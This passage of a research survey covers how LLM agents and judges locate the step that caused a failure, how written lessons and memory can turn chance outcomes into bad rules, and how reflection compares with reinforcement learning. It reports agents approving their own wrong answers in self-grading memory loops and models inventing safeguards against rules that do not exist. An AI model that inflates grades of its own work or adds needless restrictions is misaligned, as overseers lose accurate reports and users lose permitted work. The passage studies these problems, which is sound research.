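- **Binary search:** the judge says which half of the transcript contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

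Small errors add up when a judge uses binary search or checks a transcript step by step. Binary search takes about five judgments for a transcript of 29 steps, so a judge that picks the right half 80% of the time finds the step only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A step-by-step judge that raises a false alarm on 3% of harmless steps has a 44% chance of stopping before it reaches an error at step 20.

In the original tests, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of transcripts, but the best accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure was 14.2%. A random guess among nine steps would be right 11% of the time. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, reran the three prompts with GPT-4o, by then an old model. Its best results were 22.2% on the short transcripts, using the binary-search prompt, and 13.8% on the long ones,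 using the step-by-step prompt.

### Results from October 2026

Newer models do much better. Zheng and colleagues tested five commercial models on part of Who&When and report these accuracies, in percent.

| Judge | Short transcripts, agent | Short transcripts, step | Long transcripts, agent | Long transcripts, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
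| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |

The test sets apparently had 63 short transcripts and 28 long ones, about half of each group, since every figure for the short transcripts is a multiple of 1/63 and every figure for the long ones is a multiple of 1/28. On the short transcripts, GPT-5.6 Terra's 52.4% would be 33 out of 63, one more than GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 each got. On the long ones, Opus 4.8's 39.3% would be 11 out of 28, one more than Terra and Opus 5 each got.

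These samples are too small to show which of the models is best. A score of 33 out of 63 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 40% to 64%, and a score of 11 out of 28 with about 24% to 58%. The improvement over GPT-4o on short transcripts, from about 14 correct answers to 33, is too large to be explained by chance.

Agent accuracy is higher than step accuracy because one agent may take many steps. Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 long transcripts but the right step in only 10. A developer who knows which agent failed knows whose prompt to edit, but writing a lesson about what to do differently usually requires knowing the step as well. When a single agent did all the work, naming it adds no information.

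Accuracy drops further on longer attempts. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 hand-labelled failures, in which the decisive step came a median of 48 steps before the end. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge, the best of five existing methods found 13.2% of the decisive steps. A new method, which organises the records of how agents handed work to one another, found 24.1%. With this many transcripts, the gap is too large to be due to chance. *CoLFA* (2026) also follows the handoffs, starting from the final result. It improved on the best earlier accuracy by 1.84% to 3.26% on this benchmark and Who&When, and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

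### Reading the answer from a model's activations

A judge's answer may not reflect everything it has computed about the transcript. Zheng and colleagues tested this by running transcripts through seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recording each model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) at the end of every step. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations from labelled transcripts to separate decisive steps from all others. In a new transcript, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

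On average, the probes found the decisive step in 43% of short transcripts, compared with 18% for each model's best prompt. On long transcripts, the averages were 24% and 8%. The probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the decisive step in 30 of the 63 short transcripts, one more than Opus 4.8 found when prompted.

Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, which is stronger than the evidence allows. The probes show that the activations contain information related to the labels, but not that the model had identified the cause and failed to report it. The probes learned from labelled examples, which the prompted models didn't have. If annotators tended to blame early steps, or steps of a certain kind, a probe could learn that habit without detecting what went wrong. A classifier that saw only each step's position would help to rule this out, but Zheng and colleagues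 don't report one. They also tried probes at two places in every layer and don't explain how they chose which result to report. If they chose the one with the best test score, the reported figures would be inflated.

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues is better evidence that a model can use this information. They identified attention heads, components that pass information between positions in the text, that often focused on the labelled step. They then pushed the model's output towards the step those heads focused on. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy on short transcripts from 14.3% with its best prompt to 30.2%. Finding the right heads still required labelled transcripts.

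In *ReCast*, however, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared activations without training a classifier and found that the last-layer activations for the decisive step looked much like those for the steps around it. The two findings are compatible, because a trained probe can pick out one useful pattern that an overall measure of similarity would miss. Jin and colleagues had to train another network on labelled failures to separate the steps well.

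Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues needed fewer labels. Their method scores each step by comparing its activations with common patterns in failed transcripts. It then passes some of the later steps' scores back to the earlier steps they drew on, because mistakes have conspicuous consequences. In one transcript, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps trying to recover. A method that scores each step separately may identify one of those attempts as the cause instead of the click.

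With a 9-billion-parameter model, the method found 47.6% of the errors in short transcripts and 34.5% in long ones, close to the rates of the best commercial judges. It still used labels from a fifth of the transcripts to choose its settings.

### Errors that researchers put there

Human labels are expensive and open to dispute, so an alternative is to cause the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, replayed successful attempts exactly up to some step, made the agent commit an error there and let it continue. It kept the 12,326 attempts that then failed, with the inserted error as the label. *AgenTracer* combined inserted errors with counterfactual reruns to label its training data.

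An error inserted on purpose may be easier to spot than a natural one, for reasons unrelated to the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this on 311 transcripts from ALFAgent, an agent in *Who&When Pro* that does household tasks. They trained a classifier that sees only the words of one step at a time, without the task or any other step. On tasks it had not trained on, it found the inserted error in all 311 transcripts. GPT-4.1 found the error in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

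In one of these transcripts, the agent looks for a book, finds a drawer empty, then writes that "the book has been accounted for" and goes to the sofa to put it down. A reader needs to see the earlier step to know that the agent's claim is false. The classifier picked the right step without seeing the earlier one, probably from the wording of the claim. Across the transcripts, common words such as "already", "so" and "now" were among its strongest clues. Xu and Gao could not determine whether the mistakes are unusually plain in the inserted text or whether the text carries traces of how the researchers produced it.

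ALFAgent's transcripts also contain a simpler clue to where the error is. The agent normally writes some reasoning before each action, but it writes none after an inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning finds 310 of the 311 errors. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the labels, then filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text about the task, leaving the error in place. The table gives step accuracy in percent, with two training runs for each fine-tuned model.

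| Judge | Original transcripts | Reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7 and 99.7 | 64.0 and 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100.0 and 99.7 | 2.3 and 0.6 |

The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, so they had relied heavily on where the reasoning stopped. The other judges lost at most 9 points, so their scores of 50% to 60% probably reflect some reading of the transcript, even though a word count scores higher.

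Another shortcut is to guess from a step's position in the transcript. Xu and Gao tried a rule that ignores the text and names the last step or the one before it, whichever is right more often for that agent system. The rule was right in 51.4% of 6,257 text transcripts from *Who&When Pro*, but in only 2 of the 311 from ALFAgent. A judge with 50% accuracy could therefore do no better than this rule on one set of transcripts and far better on another.

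The audit also reports whether the models' wrong answers named a step before or after the actual error, which most studies of failure attribution leave out. On ALFAgent, 87 of GPT-4.1's 128 wrong answers (68%) and 105 of Claude Sonnet 5's 133 (79%) named a step after the error. These shares show little sign of a bias in either direction, because the errors came early in these transcripts, with an average of 8 steps before them and 21 after. A judge that picked a wrong step at random would choose one after the error about 73% of the time.

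### Natural failures

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built AFTraj, a benchmark that includes both inserted errors and failures that agents produced on their own. The judge reads the transcript one turn at a time, without seeing how it ends, and must name the faulty turn when it first raises an alarm. This is harder than a reflection model's task, because a reflection model can read the whole attempt and is told that it failed.

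Xu and Gao compared several methods on AFTraj's test set of 108 inserted errors and 55 natural failures. The word classifier and the probe learned from 1,264 other transcripts, while the other judges had no training on the task. The figures are in percent.

| Method | Inserted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current turn only | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 77.8 | 30.9 |
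| Qwen3-8B, asked directly | 38.0 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9 | 54.5 |

On natural failures, the prompted judges did much better than the trained classifiers. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found 30 of the 55, and Qwen3-8B found 32. The probe found only 17, although it used Qwen3-8B's activations. Zheng and colleagues found the reverse on Who&When. The probe's training data contained about twice as many inserted errors as natural failures, so it may have learned mainly what inserted errors look like.

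The type of task may also explain part of the difference, because every coding failure in the test set comes from an inserted error. Among the 68 failures on web research and similar tasks, the probe's accuracy was only 8.5 points higher on inserted errors than on natural ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

The 54.5% is also less reliable than it looks, because GPT-5.4 labelled the natural failures. Five calls to the model proposed a faulty turn, and three more checked each proposal. The label counted if at least two of the three checks confirmed that the error was real, substantial, decisive and the earliest. The scores on natural failures therefore measure agreement with another language model. The procedure also removed transcripts on which the checks failed, and those were probably the hardest to diagnose.

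Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on AFTraj and report that it identified the right step in 57.7% of Who&When transcripts, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages are consistent with 15 correct answers out of 26 for the trained judge and 16 out of 42 for GPT-4.1, so the score apparently counts only transcripts that the judge flagged as containing an error. If so, the trained judge identified the right step in one fewer transcript than GPT-4.1 and scored higher because it flagged fewer transcripts.

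### Failures with several defensible causes

Suppose the corridor has two keys, one at action 1 and another at action 5. Either would open the door, but the agent walks past both. By the usual definition, action 1 is the decisive step, so a judge that names action 5 is wrong, even though "take the key at action 5" would be a good lesson.

Real transcripts often leave this kind of choice. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read 289 failed attempts and marked every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. So when one expert marked a step, a given colleague had also marked it only about 48% of the time. The experts disagreed partly because they had different strategies in mind. Where one expected the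 agents to start with a web search, another might accept starting with code.

These figures suggest that some answers scored as wrong on single-label benchmarks are reasonable. They don't set an upper limit on judges' accuracy on Who&When, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and two people who agree on the main mistake may still disagree on minor ones.

In and colleagues therefore scored judges differently. They ran each judge three times, ranked the steps by how many runs had marked them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short transcripts and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. Combining one run each from three different models usually worked better than combining three runs of the same model, with scores of up to 0.82 on short transcripts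 and 0.50 on long ones.

In and colleagues go too far when they conclude from these results that earlier low scores reflected the design of the benchmarks and not the ability of the models. Even with the partial credit their measure gives, the best single judge earned less than half the maximum on long transcripts. Step accuracy on Who&When has also risen a great deal since 2025 with the same single labels, so much of the early weakness must have been in the models.

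Rerunning the task with the model's correction avoids the problem of relying on a single label for the failed step, because any correction that works counts. In the ReplayRCA experiment described earlier, the best model's corrections led to success in 55.8% of reruns. The transcripts and scoring differed, but this result also suggests that a strong model finds a useful cause about half the time.

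### How accurate a reflection has to be

Whether half is enough depends on what happens to the wrong diagnoses. Suppose a fraction p of an agent's lessons are right. Each right lesson raises its success rate by g points, and each wrong one lowers it by c points, for instance by wasting turns. If the agent keeps every lesson without a test, the average effect is positive only when

pg > (1 − p)c, or p > c / (g + c)

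If a wrong lesson does as much harm as a right one does good, untested lessons help on average only when more than half of them are right. The best judges are right about half the time on short transcripts and less often on long ones. At the 24.1% accuracy from *LongRCA Bench*, untested lessons help on average only if a wrong one does less than about a third as much harm as a right one does good.

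Step accuracy is only a rough guide to p. The agent in the desk-lamp example blamed its plan but still recorded the fact it needed. Another model might find the right step and suggest a useless correction. Many wrong lessons are also harmless because they concern situations that never come up again.

Reflection can work with less accurate diagnoses if each rewrite is tested, because a wrong diagnosis then leads to a failed test instead of a permanent bad rule. If the test is reliable and the diagnoses are independent, it takes an average of 1/p rewrites to reach one based on a correct diagnosis, where p is the probability that a diagnosis is correct. That is 2.5 rewrites at 39.3% accuracy and 7.6 at 13.2%. In practice it may take more, because a model that misreads a transcript once may misread it the same way again. Using models from different families should help, because In and colleagues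 found that they disagree with one another more than repeated runs of one model do.

Testing a rewritten prompt on a few tasks removes only some of the wrong rewrites. Suppose the agent passes 50% of its tasks, a right rewrite raises this to 90%, and a wrong one changes nothing. On a batch of three tasks, as in GEPA, the right rewrite beats the old prompt 76% of the time and the wrong one 34% of the time. If 39.3% of the rewrites are right before the test, about 59% of those that pass are right.

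The number of rewrites matters when attempts are long, because testing each rewrite means running three tasks with the old prompt and three with the new one. For software repairs that use 131,000 tokens per attempt, 7.6 rewrites would take about 6 million tokens before any validation, compared with about 2 million for 2.5 rewrites.

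## Do written lessons turn luck into rules?

An agent sometimes chooses well and fails only because it was unlucky. A judge that looks for the step that caused the failure assumes that there is one, so the resulting lesson may tell the agent to stop doing the right thing.

### How much one failure should count

Suppose a tool has succeeded in 204 of its last 240 runs. If every reliability between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior), its estimated reliability is (204 + 1) / (240 + 2) = 0.847, so an agent that uses it once a day will see it fail about once a week. One more failure lowers the estimate only to 205 / 243 = 0.844. An alternative tool that has succeeded in 145 of 240 runs has an estimate of 0.603, so the agent has no reason to switch.

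A TD learner can also overreact to recent results. With a constant step size of 0.1, one failure lowers a value of 0.85 to 0.85 − 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.765, a drop about 24 times as large as it should be. In the long run, the learner's estimate is as noisy as an average of only 19 results. Averaging all the results fixes this, as does shrinking the step size as results accumulate. The correct update above has a step size of 1/243. However, a learner that uses either method adjusts slowly when a tool has really broken.

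Even with the constant step size, the TD learner would need four failures in a row before it preferred the worse tool. A written lesson has no step size, so a sentence such as "use the other tool" can reverse the choice at once.

### Lessons written after assigned outcomes

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often written lessons turn luck into rules. The experiment had 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, each with two interchangeable tools. In a log of 180 to 365 runs per tool, the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki set the outcome to either a success or a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson about that run using ReasoningBank's instructions, which differ for successes and failures.

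A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the previous result and one note from memory, then had to name the tool it would call first in the next run. The note was either the lesson, a lesson written after the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Every session had the full log, so the lesson added no evidence about the tools. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the main run, which collected 90,084 answers from 11 models.

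After a chance failure of the better tool, readers with the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for readers with either the irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success. When the better tool had succeeded, readers chose the worse one 0.1% of the time with either the matching lesson or the irrelevant note. The effect of the lesson is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 12.6.

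The effect was +0.042 in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and +0.181 in the other half. Reasonable caution could explain some of the larger effect, since a failure may mean that the tool is down. But with the reliabilities of 0.847 and 0.603 above, switching is the better choice only if the reader thought, before the failure, that there was at least a 6% chance of the tool being down. According to the logs, the tools had been stable for months. Readers with the irrelevant note also almost never switched.

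The models also differ widely, which the average does not show. The table gives the percentage of times each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The two middle columns of figures are for lessons written with changed instructions.

| Model | Lesson | Lesson, decision judged first | Lesson, "no change" allowed | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
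| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

For the five Claude and GPT models, the effect was reliably below 0.10, though for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna it was probably small but not zero. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool.

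Lucky successes had no comparable effect. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, readers chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. One possible reason for the difference is that ReasoningBank's failure instruction has the model explain why the attempt failed, which presupposes that the attempt was flawed. Another is that the log contradicted any lesson in favour of the worse tool. An agent without such a log might be easier to mislead, but Nakayashiki did not test one.

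The failure lessons also had little effect when the better tool had just succeeded. Readers with a lesson from an earlier failure then chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The lessons' effect looks more like a brief overreaction that can return after each failure than a permanent rule. If the tools' success rates differ by 25 percentage points, the extra switching lowers the success rate of the run after a failure by about 2.8 percentage points.

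Some of the lessons were sensible, but the reader misapplied them. After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. This advice was about recovering from an error, but the reader turned it into a rule about which tool to prefer. In the next run, its first choice was a tool with 196 successes in 365 runs over one with 309. Nakayashiki did not measure how often that happened.

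The experiment covers one lesson, read once, in a choice between two tools that the reader never ran. It has no comparison note that only restates the failure, so some of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice. The effect could be larger or smaller in an agent with hundreds of stored lessons.

### When errors stay in memory

A wrong lesson could lead the agent to act in ways that produce more wrong lessons. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for persistent errors in existing logs of Reflexion on ALFWorld's household tasks, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the agent. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, at least half of the later reflections nearly copied earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent was told at the start of every attempt to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but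 it wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave.

It is less clear how much harm these reflections did. When Dixit and colleagues erased the memory before every attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on its first try. With memory, those two had taken seven and eight attempts. The agent did not solve any of the other 14 in ten attempts. But in the original logs, it apparently solved ten of those 14 within ten attempts, with the wrong reflections in memory, so the two sets of runs may not be comparable. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all its reflections but still solved only two tasks.

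Errors can also persist because the agent grades its own work. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers then tested an agent on 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark that asks for database queries. For each question, the agent read four similar past cases with the grades it had given them, wrote a query, graded it and stored it.

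Let e be the agent's error rate, ℓ the share of wrong queries it approves and s the share of correct queries it approves. The share of approved memories that are wrong is then

q = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

Asadolahi and colleagues found that 76% of wrong answers (ℓ) and 90% of right answers (s) were marked correct. The agent's error rate (e) was 32% when it read no wrong cases marked as correct, and rose by 0.38 times the share of such cases among those it read. If e stayed at 0.32, wrong cases would make up 28% of the memories marked correct (q). If bad memories raised e, and the added errors produced more bad memories, q would settle at 0.45. The observed figure was 0.42, and Asadolahi and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors compound.

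A simpler explanation is that the 32% comes from questions whose similar past cases contained no approved errors, and these were probably easier than average. Using the agent's error rate over all the questions, e = 0.46, the formula gives q = 0.42 with no feedback. Asadolahi and colleagues did find that errors rose with bad memories within each of three difficulty levels, but the agent could still tend to get questions about the same awkward database wrong together. The agent with memory also scored slightly higher than one without, at 54.0% against 52.4%.

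A change to the grades gives better evidence that approved errors do harm. A program withdrew approval from any stored query that crashed, returned nothing useful or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong. The agent was otherwise identical and its memories were the same type of record, but accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, with gains of 1.9 and 3.9 points in two runs.

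Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied the full loop from lesson to trajectory to new lesson. Over ten rounds, one version of their agent stored the guidance it wrote for each task, while another deleted the guidance after use and kept only the trajectories and outcomes. Deleting the guidance raised success on new tasks in all four comparisons, by 3.3 and 6.7 points with Qwen3-Coder-Next and by 12.3 and 28.0 points with Llama 4 Scout. We would expect this if errors in one lesson carried over into the next, but guidance written for one task may also suit the next task badly.

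### Damage from rewriting alone

Memory can deteriorate even without luck or wrong grades. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 33 grid puzzles and had it rewrite its lessons as it went through the set. Its accuracy on the same puzzles was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten.

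| What the model could do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Add lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the original examples and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Editing old lessons caused much of the harm, and seeing them while writing new ones caused more. The problem also affected stronger models. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory as a coding agent, its accuracy rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400.

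The order in which tasks arrive also introduces chance. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ReasoningBank and an older method, Agent Workflow Memory, with GPT-5-mini on web tasks. They supplied the true outcome after each task, so mistaken grading was not a factor. In the usual order, which starts with easier tasks, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena over an agent without memory, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In shuffled orders, performance fell by 4.5 points.

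Memory also increased the variation between repeated runs in 17 of 24 cases. Ye and colleagues attribute this to early random differences that grow as later lessons build on them. The count is only suggestive, because each case has just three runs and both memory methods share the same baseline. The shuffled result is more worrying for a developer, because real users don't send their easiest requests first.

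### Judging the decision and allowing no change

Nakayashiki tested two revisions of the writing instructions. The first told the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. This lowered the rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same instruction after both successes and failures and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. It lowered the rate to 3.1%, but it combined two changes, so we can't tell which one mattered. Neither revision helped Mistral Large 4 much.

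Both changes seem worth making, since they add only a few sentences to a prompt. But every failure in Nakayashiki's experiment was a temporary error. If a tool has really broken, a model told not to conclude much from one outcome may keep recommending it.

Letting a model change nothing may not be enough if the rest of the process requires changes. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models records of a board game and asked which safeguards to add. Every move was legal, so the correct answer was none. In 15 of 60 runs where some games happened to repeat a square, the models added a safeguard against breaking a nonexistent rule. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of those 15. The models never did this when the records had no such pattern.

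The original prompt referred to "failing games". When the researchers used neutral wording instead, the invented failures disappeared from single proposals. They returned in a loop that could add safeguards but never remove them. A useless safeguard is hard to detect in such a loop because it passes any check that tests only whether failures have stopped.

### Pooling attempts before writing

Comparing several attempts reduces the role of luck, but luck still matters when there are only a few. Suppose one tool succeeds 85% of the time and another 60%. If the agent tries each four times, the worse tool will come out ahead about 10% of the time and tie about 23% of the time. With counts from 240 runs, the order is almost never wrong. A model should therefore use such counts, where they exist, when it writes the lesson, as Claude Opus 5.5 did.

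Pooling attempts also helps with errors that aren't due to luck. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), people checked stored lessons from customer-service tasks for advice that repeated or justified a mistake the agent had made. Such advice made up 22% of lessons when the agent reflected on a single attempt, 16% with ReasoningBank and 11% when ReasoningBank compared four attempts. It fell to 5% when two different models each made two attempts, a third model wrote the lessons, and the first two had to approve each one. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons were checked, so the margins of error are unknown.

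Bad lessons of this kind lowered the agent's success rate. On selected new tasks where the agent retrieved one, it succeeded in 40% of 60 runs, compared with 55% when the lesson was removed and 65% when it was corrected. Review by two models rejected 88% of the incorrect lessons, but also 18% of the correct ones.

The reviewers only read the existing attempts and never tested a lesson by rerunning the task, so they may share a misunderstanding with the models that made the attempts. On Asadolahi and colleagues' factual questions, when three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes all agreed about one of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, they were right only 21% of the time. Checking answers against retrieved documents was far more reliable, because it added evidence the models didn't already have.

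## Where reflection beats reinforcement learning and where it loses

Few studies have run reflection and reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and most of those gave the two methods different feedback, models or amounts of computation. A reported advantage for either method therefore means little unless we know which of these were the same for both.

### Turning feedback into an advantage

The most direct test of credit itself is in *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models*. Its method, RICL, measures how much written feedback changes an agent's choice of action. For each step of a finished attempt:

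1. A reflector model reads the state, the action and everything that followed, and writes feedback for that state.
2. The program adds the feedback to the agent's prompt for the same state.
3. It compares the probability of each action with and without the feedback.

Let π₀ be the agent without the feedback and π′ the agent with it. Suppose an agent wants a high advantage but pays a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from π₀. Its best new policy is proportional to π₀(a | s) × exp(A(s, a) / β). RICL assumes that feedback changes the agent in this way and solves for the advantage:

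A(s, a) = β × (log(π′(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) + log Z(s))

Z(s) is a constant for each state that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. RICL averages the result over n attempts.

In the corridor, the agent takes the key with probability 0.5. If the feedback raises this to 0.9, the log ratio is 0.59 for taking the key and −1.61 for walking past it. Adding log Z = 0.51 gives +1.10 and −1.10, and multiplying by β = 0.455 gives the true advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. At actions 2 to 9 the agent has only one option, so its probability can't change and the credit is zero.

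The size of the credit depends on how readily the agent follows advice. If the same feedback raised the probability to 0.99, taking the key would seem about twice as valuable.

In a test on the key-and-door row described earlier, which has ten cells and known true advantages, RICL with about 10 attempts for each state and action was as accurate as Monte Carlo estimation with about 1,000. Monte Carlo estimation averages the final rewards of many attempts.

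This 100-fold reduction is impressive, but the test suited RICL. The prompt mentioned a locked door and a key on the ground, so the model's prior knowledge fitted the task almost perfectly. The comparison also omitted TD learning, which might have needed fewer attempts than Monte Carlo estimation.

The Monte Carlo estimates also improved less than expected with more attempts. In an appendix, their mean squared error fell from 0.129 with 1,000 attempts to 0.049 with 10,000, but was still 0.045 with a million. Random error alone should shrink about tenfold with every tenfold increase in attempts. The estimates seem to differ systematically from the reference values, perhaps because of a limit on the length of attempts, and this may have made Monte Carlo estimation look worse than it is.

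RICL identified the steps that mattered better than asking a model to name them. Across 1,000 trajectories, a model asked for the critical state found only the moment when the agent picked up the key. The true advantages also showed an earlier critical state, where the agent had to decide to walk towards the key and often didn't. RICL found both because it bases credit on the agent's own probabilities.

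### A theorem that bad advice also satisfies

The same paper proves that, for any two policies that give every action a nonzero probability, there is a reward function for which RICL's formula gives the correct advantage. The theorem doesn't show that this function is the actual task's reward.

Such a reward function always exists, because we can set the reward for each action to the advantage that RICL calculated. These rewards average to zero in every state, so every state has a value of zero and each action's advantage equals its reward.

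Suppose the reflector wrongly writes "ignore the key". The agent becomes less likely to take the key, and RICL gives taking it a negative advantage. The theorem still holds, but for a reward that favors walking past keys. Only the experiment, where the true advantages are known, shows that the fitted reward can match the real one. For a software repair, nobody can calculate the true advantages, so a developer would have to estimate them with reruns.

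### Training an agent on the feedback

RICOL, from the same paper, uses these advantages to update the agent's weights. In each round, training moves the agent part of the way from π₀ towards π′. The researchers tested it on four tasks in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows instructions such as going to an object or opening a door. Attempts were limited to 16 or 32 actions, and the only positive reward came at the end. The agent was Llama 3.2 3B and the reflector was GPT-4o mini.

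PPO with another 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5 3B, needed about 20,000 actions in the environment on most tasks. RICOL reached similar success rates with about a tenth as many. It also used about a fiftieth as many actions as PPO with a small network that started with no knowledge of language. Reflexion improved quickly but soon levelled off. Its lessons were general, such as advice to move closer to the goal, whereas RICOL's feedback was about a particular state.

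RICOL had help from GPT-4o mini, and PPO did not. The trained agent beat GPT-4o mini, which succeeded at most 40% of the time on any of the tasks, so RICOL did more than copy it. RICOL's final scores also come after a second stage of training on the real rewards, so they don't show how well the agent could do with reflections alone.

RICOL used fewer actions than PPO but didn't always take less time. On the two tasks with the longer limit, RICOL took almost ten hours on two GPUs, while PPO with the small network took under four hours on one older GPU. PPO with the 3-billion-parameter model took 24 hours on four GPUs. Using fewer actions matters most when each action is slow or expensive, which is rarely true in a grid world.

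The researchers also trained the agent with a similar update that gave every action in an attempt the same final reward. This version kept up with RICOL only on the easiest task, where the untrained agent already succeeded 25% of the time. That is good evidence that feedback on individual steps helped, although the feedback also passed on some of GPT-4o mini's knowledge.

In another test, the researchers replaced the reflector with simple notes telling the agent to keep or change each action. Training still worked well when only 70% of the notes were right. But the errors were random, so they tended to cancel out. A reflector that misreads the same situation every time would do more damage.

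### GEPA against GRPO

RICOL uses reflection to train weights. Agrawal and colleagues compared GRPO, which trains weights, with GEPA, which rewrites only the prompt. They ran both on Qwen3 8B with the same six tasks and starting prompts. Scores are in percent.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
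| HoVer (checking claims against articles) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GRPO made 24,000 attempts on each task, and GEPA's average score was about 6 points higher than GRPO's. The first version of the GEPA paper reported GEPA's largest lead as 20%, and the conference version reports it as 19 points, on HotpotQA.

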